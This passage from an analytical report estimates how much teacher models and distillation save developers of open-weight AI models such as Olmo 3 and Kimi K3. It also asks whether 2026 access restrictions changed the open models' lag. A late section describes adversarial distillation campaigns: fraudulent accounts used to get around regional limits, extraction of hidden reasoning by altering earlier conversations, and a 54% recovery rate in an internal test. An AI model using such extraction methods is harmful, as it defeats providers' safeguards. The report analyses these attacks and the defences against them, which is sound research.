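where T is each model's teacher factor and S is how much its developer's other methods save. Six is an upper bound on T_Olmo only if Alibaba's teachers saved nothing and Ai2's other methods were at least as good as Alibaba's. If the older models that wrote part of Qwen3's pretraining text were worth 2×, and the other methods were equally good, Olmo 3's teachers could have been worth 12×. The sixfold figure is safer as a limit on how much more Olmo 3 gained from its teachers than Qwen3 did.

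This limit is probably loose, because the two models don't perform equally well. Epoch AI writes that Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on multiple benchmarks, but it could still be somewhat worse overall, which is how Ai2 describes it. Making up a deficit of 0.1 on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues takes 1.8 times as much compute. A deficit of that size would cut the saving from 6× to 3.3×, and a deficit of 0.3 would eliminate it.

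Olmo 3 also came out about seven months after Qwen3. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 6× a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, seven months account for a 2.8× saving. At Scher's median rate of 16× a year, they account for 5×. OLMo 2 32B came out about six months after Qwen2.5-32B, which accounts for a 2.4× saving at the slower rate, compared with the reported 3×. Both Olmo models therefore did about as well as expected from their release dates. Their teachers may still have mattered, since most developers used teachers and the general trend includes any resulting gains.

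The saving doubled from one generation to the next mainly because Alibaba doubled its training data, while Ai2 used about as much as before. The formula that DeepMind fitted for Chinchilla predicts that training a 32-billion-parameter model on 35 trillion tokens instead of 5.9 trillion lowers its loss by only about 2%. Developers still use that much text because a small, heavily trained model is cheap to run. A modest improvement in the data could make up for a 2% difference, so a sixfold saving in tokens is much less impressive here than it would be for a model trained on less text. However, the formula is unreliable this far beyond the experiments it was based on, and small differences in loss can matter on hard problems.

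The token count also leaves out the compute used to run the teachers. Lambert writes in Interconnects that Ai2 used millions of GPU-hours on the Frontier supercomputer, along with cloud credits, for synthetic data. Olmo 3's pretraining would have taken about 0.8 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their theoretical speed, and Qwen3-32B's about 4.8 million. Frontier's chips are slower than H100s. If the synthetic data took the equivalent of 1 million H100-hours, Ai2's total would be 1.8 million and the saving would fall from 6× to 2.7×. Including the compute Alibaba used for synthetic text would raise the ratio, but nobody outside the company knows how much it used.

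The Olmo 3 family offers a cleaner comparison. Ai2 trained RL-Zero 7B by reinforcement learning directly from the Olmo 3 base model, while the family's ordinary 7-billion-parameter reasoning model first learned from worked answers. The two models share a size, pretraining and developer. But Ai2 made RL-Zero to study how a base model's data affects reinforcement learning, not to see how far the method could go with equal resources, so a gap between their final scores wouldn't give a teacher factor. Because Ai2 publishes its data and intermediate versions, an outside group could extend both runs and compare the compute each needs to reach the same score, though this would measure only the effect of teachers used in post-training.

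### Chatbot text in the training data

Olmo 3's pretraining data shows how hard it is to say where a teacher's influence begins. It includes scientific papers that Ai2 converted from PDF files with olmOCR, a small model built for the purpose. Lambert describes a typical process for such tools, in which a developer uses GPT to label an initial batch of documents, trains the converter on them, and then trains a new language model on the converted text. He asks whether that final model is distilled from GPT. In this report's terms, GPT is an indirect teacher, but it contributes hardly any knowledge, because scientists wrote the papers. Without GPT, the developer would mainly lack legible text of those papers.

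Stray chatbot output on the web could matter more, because it contains a model's own explanations. People have posted a lot of it since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Nobody appears to have measured how much of it ends up in training data, or how much it helps. Even a tiny share could be large by post-training standards. If 0.1% of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens came from chatbots, that would be about 6 billion tokens, more than the 4 billion that DeepSeek used to train R1's students. Most posted chatbot text is probably much less useful than R1's worked reasoning, so a larger volume does not imply a larger effect.

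Quality filters could also increase the share of chatbot output in training data. Chatbots write clean explanatory prose, which filters like FineWeb-Edu's select for. That filter kept about 9% of its source text. If 0.1% of the source were chatbot output and the filter kept all of it, chatbot output would make up about 1.2% of the filtered text. Nobody seems to have measured how strongly real filters favour such text.

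The best evidence that models can learn to reason without a teacher is DeepSeek's early experiment, in which a base model learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. Beren Millidge, a developer at Zyphra, relies on it in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, though he concedes that the process was less efficient and the result slightly odd. The base model had also learned from recent web text, which may have included reasoning by other models. The experiment therefore shows that a developer doesn't have to supply worked reasoning deliberately, but not how well the method works on a model that has never seen another model's reasoning.

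Older web text would allow a direct test, and Li and colleagues' collection from before 2023 is more than large enough. A researcher could train one model on that text and another on the same amount of newer text, using a filter that no model helped to build, and then give both the same reinforcement learning. Comparing the compute each model needs to reach a given score would show how much the newer text helps.

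Newer pages also contain more discussion of benchmark questions and more recent knowledge, and some sites now block the programs that collect text. The test would therefore need problems written after all of the training data, and a third model trained on old text plus a known amount of chatbot output. If the third model did as well as the one trained on newer text, chatbot output would be the likely cause of the difference between the first two.

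The two main runs would cost about $1 million together, which isn't prohibitive. Each would train a 7-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens. Both runs would take about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in total, or 350,000 H100-hours at the same 40% efficiency and $3 an hour. If the model trained on old text needed twice as much compute, recent experiments with a "teacher-free" version would have underestimated the full teacher factor by up to 2×.

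### How far behind are open models?

No released model provides a clean control, so another approach is to look at how quickly open-weight developers catch up with the frontier. Epoch AI put open models about four months behind in May 2026. This figure is normally the time since a leading model first performed as well as today's best open model. The time until an open model matches today's frontier is a forecast and can be much longer.

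The answer also depends on the benchmark. Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimated its lag in several ways:

| Measure | Estimated lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, compared with the nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, compared with the fitted trend | 2.9 months |
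| Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with the nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with the fitted trend | 6.1 months |

The Epoch index uses the same kind of model as Ho and colleagues' capability scale. At the time, 58% of the Artificial Analysis index came from agentic tasks and short coding problems, which Chinese developers have focused on. The Epoch estimates use a preliminary score that scaling01 calculated from the results then available.

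scaling01 estimated the forward-looking lag by projecting when models from Moonshot and Zhipu would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected users in April 2026. The central estimates are about nine months after that release. All of these figures are based only on performance, so they exclude any extra parameters or tokens that a follower needs to reach the same score.

The lag was about the same at the end of the year. Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, estimates that Chinese open models are four to six months behind the closed frontier. American open models have usually been eight or nine months behind, although Amazon's Ergo, released in December, was only about six months behind.

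The usual difference of three or four months is an unreliable measure of the value of copying Claude and GPT. Even if American open-weight developers are more likely to respect the terms of service, the groups also differ in staff, money and ambition. Some American developers also learn from Chinese open models, and would then share the benefit of any earlier copying. A narrowing gap therefore wouldn't show that direct access to frontier models had become less useful.

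### Competing with a tenth of the compute

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. In April 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked whether developers with a tenth of the compute could make up the difference through efficiency. He considered three ways: inventing better methods, copying other companies' methods, and training on rivals' outputs. Each helps a smaller company catch up only if it helps that company more than its larger rivals, because a method that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves the tenfold gap unchanged.

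Ho doubts that smaller companies will invent better methods faster. A shortage of compute can encourage them to take risks, and he credits DeepSeek with clever work such as GRPO. But AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, where having more is an advantage. Larger companies also pay better, and they produced the modern transformer models, scaling laws and the first reasoning models. Some methods save more in larger runs, which also favours larger companies.

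Developers can copy methods quickly. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within about seven months with little public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But larger companies can copy too, especially when a smaller rival publishes its model. Even a company that learned a new method immediately might need three months for a new training run. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that copying hasn't removed the need for research.

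This leaves training on rivals' outputs, which Ho thinks helps smaller companies most. His examples include Olmo 3 and the models trained on R1's outputs. He also cites OpenAI's mini models, which he thinks plausibly have several times fewer parameters than their teacher models. In direct comparisons, human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. From these cases, he guesses that a developer can use several times less compute while keeping a broad range of abilities. He would "weakly guess" that this narrows a tenfold gap several times but doesn't close it.

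Ho makes clear that this is an expert's guess, and none of his examples includes a version trained without a teacher. The savings are also of different kinds, training tokens for Olmo 3 and parameters for the mini models, and neither converts simply into training compute.

The lag offers a rough check. If a follower has R times less training compute than the leader and reaches the same capability after m months, then

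R = 6^(m/12) × A

The first factor is general progress, at Ho and colleagues' rate of 6× a year. A is the advantage the follower gets from teachers, copying or anything else that helps it more than the leader.

| Leader's advantage in training compute (R) | A, with a lag of 4 months | A, with a lag of 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 5.5× | 4.1× |
| 3× | 1.7× | 1.2× |

With a tenfold compute gap, A is several-fold, much as Ho guesses. But his tenfold figure is for total spending on compute, including experiments and serving customers, and the gap between final training runs may be smaller. A threefold gap would leave little to attribute to teacher models. The gap may have been tenfold for at least one well-known pair, o1 and R1. Epoch AI speculatively guesses that o1 used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times its estimate for R1.

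A includes copied methods, and would also include score gains from targeting particular benchmarks, so it isn't a teacher factor. The result is also sensitive to the assumed rate of progress, which is very uncertain. Scher's 16× wouldn't be a suitable replacement, because it already includes the advantages of catching up.

Ho weakly guesses that neither the compute gap nor the capability gap has changed much over time. If so, A has been fairly steady. Teachers could still contribute to the fall in cost, because each new capability could get the same gain once, when followers reach it. In the table's example of a tenfold gap and a four-month lag, A would make up 74% of the cost decline on a log scale over those four months, and teachers could account for some or all of that share. With a threefold gap, A would make up 46%.

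### Lambert's doubts about frontier teachers

Lambert doesn't think distillation is crucial to Chinese developers' post-training results, or that its effect would be easy to see in the lag. Part of his argument is that DeepSeek made only about 150,000 exchanges with Claude in the campaign that Anthropic reported in February 2026, which he considers negligible for a model of DeepSeek's size. But Moonshot and MiniMax collected far more. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimates their combined total at 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. That is enough to improve post-training meaningfully.

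Volume is a crude measure, as Lambert says. By his figures, DeepSeek's exchanges would contain 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, and DeepSeek had used about 4 billion to train R1's student models. But those students hadn't yet learned to reason at length. A company that already has a strong reasoning model would need examples of something that model can't do.

Lambert's stronger argument is that reinforcement learning spends most of its compute generating attempts, which a model has to make itself, so a developer can't buy them from a rival. As companies spend more on reinforcement learning, less of the final performance comes from the fine-tuning examples that a teacher can supply. He concludes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation is becoming less important. This fits the experiments in which practice improved a model well beyond its worked answers.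 But the teacher factor may not fall along with the teacher's share of the performance gain. If a model needs a few worked answers to start learning a new kind of problem, removing them could still raise the cost considerably.

Lambert expects a frontier teacher to be most useful in that situation. His example is CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics on which American companies are far ahead. A Chinese developer could collect similar problems, have a frontier model solve them and use the answers for initial fine-tuning. He also thinks Anthropic's Fable 5 came out too late to have influenced Kimi K3, which was released 37 days later. Earlier Claude models could still have influenced it.

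Lambert's doubts are mostly about rivals' frontier models, not teachers in general. He calls synthetic data arguably the most useful method researchers have for improving models day to day. He describes commercial models as a way for a developer short of chips to get more compute, since the seller's chips produce the data. Both views could be right if the overall teacher factor is large but older or open models can provide most of it. Lambert has a stake in the question because he builds open models and opposes restrictions that could harm them. Anthropic has a stake on the other side.

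Millidge also describes how a developer could manage without any of these teachers. It could have a model attempt each problem many times, keep the correct answers and fine-tune the model on them before starting reinforcement learning, though this takes more compute. It could also pay experts to write out their reasoning, as American companies do. He thinks China has plenty of suitable experts, but that developers there, like his own company, prefer models because models are much cheaper and easier to deal with.

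If he is right, the teacher factor could be larger in money than in FLOP. Training compute doesn't include experts' wages, so a comparison in FLOP would leave out the main cost of losing a teacher.

### Have restrictions on access changed the lag?

A sudden loss of access to frontier teacher models would test these claims. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj argued in July 2026 that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes before locking in new restrictions. No event study comparing developers' progress before and after the restrictions appears to have been published.

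The earlier restrictions wouldn't have been much use for testing how much falling costs depend on frontier teacher models. Google stopped showing Gemini's full reasoning, which Lambert thinks was probably for fear of distillation, but other models remained available. Anthropic's regional limits barred Chinese developers, but the 16 million exchanges it reported in February 2026 came through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

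The restrictions of late 2026 seem to have been more effective. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that from 31 August, Anthropic stopped new customers from altering parts of earlier conversations with its latest models, to protect the models' hidden reasoning. Since 24 September it has also charged for some of the requests it blocks. Anthropic claims a 90 to 99% reduction in reasoning tokens, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. KultureGeek notes that no independent party has audited the figure and that distillers may have turned to other companies.

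GPT-6 Astra was a possible source of frontier reasoning for developers of open-weight models. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal test in which attackers recovered the model's hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts. OpenAI did not reduce this rate to 0.2% until GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November.

Even a hundredfold reduction might leave enough tokens to be useful. Anthropic had earlier counted 180 million messages in five months. At 10,000 tokens each, that is 1.8 trillion tokens. If a tenfold to hundredfold reduction applied to all of them, 18 to 180 billion tokens would remain over a similar period, compared with the 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. Developers can also reuse whatever they collected before the restrictions.

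Lambert's estimate of a four-to-six-month lag dates from 2 December, which is too early to show much of an effect. Because data collection, training and testing take time, a model released that autumn would mostly reflect data its developer had collected before September. An effect would be more likely to appear in models released during 2027.

A simple event study would compare developers who depended on frontier models with others who didn't:

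effect = (change in lag for dependent developers) − (change in lag for the others)

If the lag grew from five months to eight in the first group and from six to seven in the second, the estimated effect would be two months, or 1.35× in compute at a rate of progress of 6× a year. Subtracting the second group's change from the first's removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a pause in new releases at the frontier. This matters because scaling01 suspects that American companies have been holding back their best models, which would make everyone else's lag look shorter.

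Large technology companies might serve as the second group. In Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, the investor Kevin Xu expects a cut-off to hurt independent developers most, because companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have valuable data of their own, though he expects even the independents' setback to be temporary. But large companies can also get chips more easily. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) lists access to more chips among the other ways China could catch up, and Lambert's podcast discusses new US limits on remote access to chips in November 2026. If those limits hurt independent developers more, the comparison would overstate the effect of losing teacher models.

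Comparing progress in different subjects within the same company would help separate the effect of losing a teacher model from that of a chip shortage. Lambert says Claude was an unusually valuable teacher for agentic work in early 2026, while many models could teach mathematics. Losing access to Claude should therefore slow progress in agentic coding more than in mathematics, whereas a chip shortage should slow both. Researchers would need fixed sets of problems in each subject, because companies keep revising the public indexes. They would also need to know each model's training compute, since a developer could offset the loss of a teacher by using more compute.

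The closest existing attempt works in reverse, using the pace of progress to estimate when large-scale distillation began. In it, scaling01 looked for the point at which Chinese models started improving unusually fast, and found that they had improved faster than American ones since some time between August and October 2025. Correcting for the index's upper limit of 100 didn't change this result, but scaling01 doesn't consider it a good estimate. Catching up may be easier than advancing the frontier, developers may have targeted the index's tasks, and the analysis followed the two fastest-improving Chinese companies.

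OpenAI tested how much a student model gains from a teacher's exact reasoning, which OpenAI withholds from users. It trained copies of one pretrained student on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy was trained with the exact reasoning, and the other with only the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that a normal user sees. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the student trained with the exact reasoning usually did better after the first round of fine-tuning. After further training, it did better only at the highest amount of compute tested, while the other student did better at lower amounts.

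OpenAI still concludes that hiding the reasoning can limit the transfer of dangerous cyber abilities. At most compute budgets in the test, though, a developer who lost the hidden reasoning but kept the visible answers would have been no worse off. Both students had a frontier teacher, so the experiment doesn't show what either would have achieved without one. If distillers kept collecting visible answers after the 2026 restrictions, an event study of those restrictions would likewise measure only the value of the hidden reasoning, which may be only a small part of what a frontier teacher provides.
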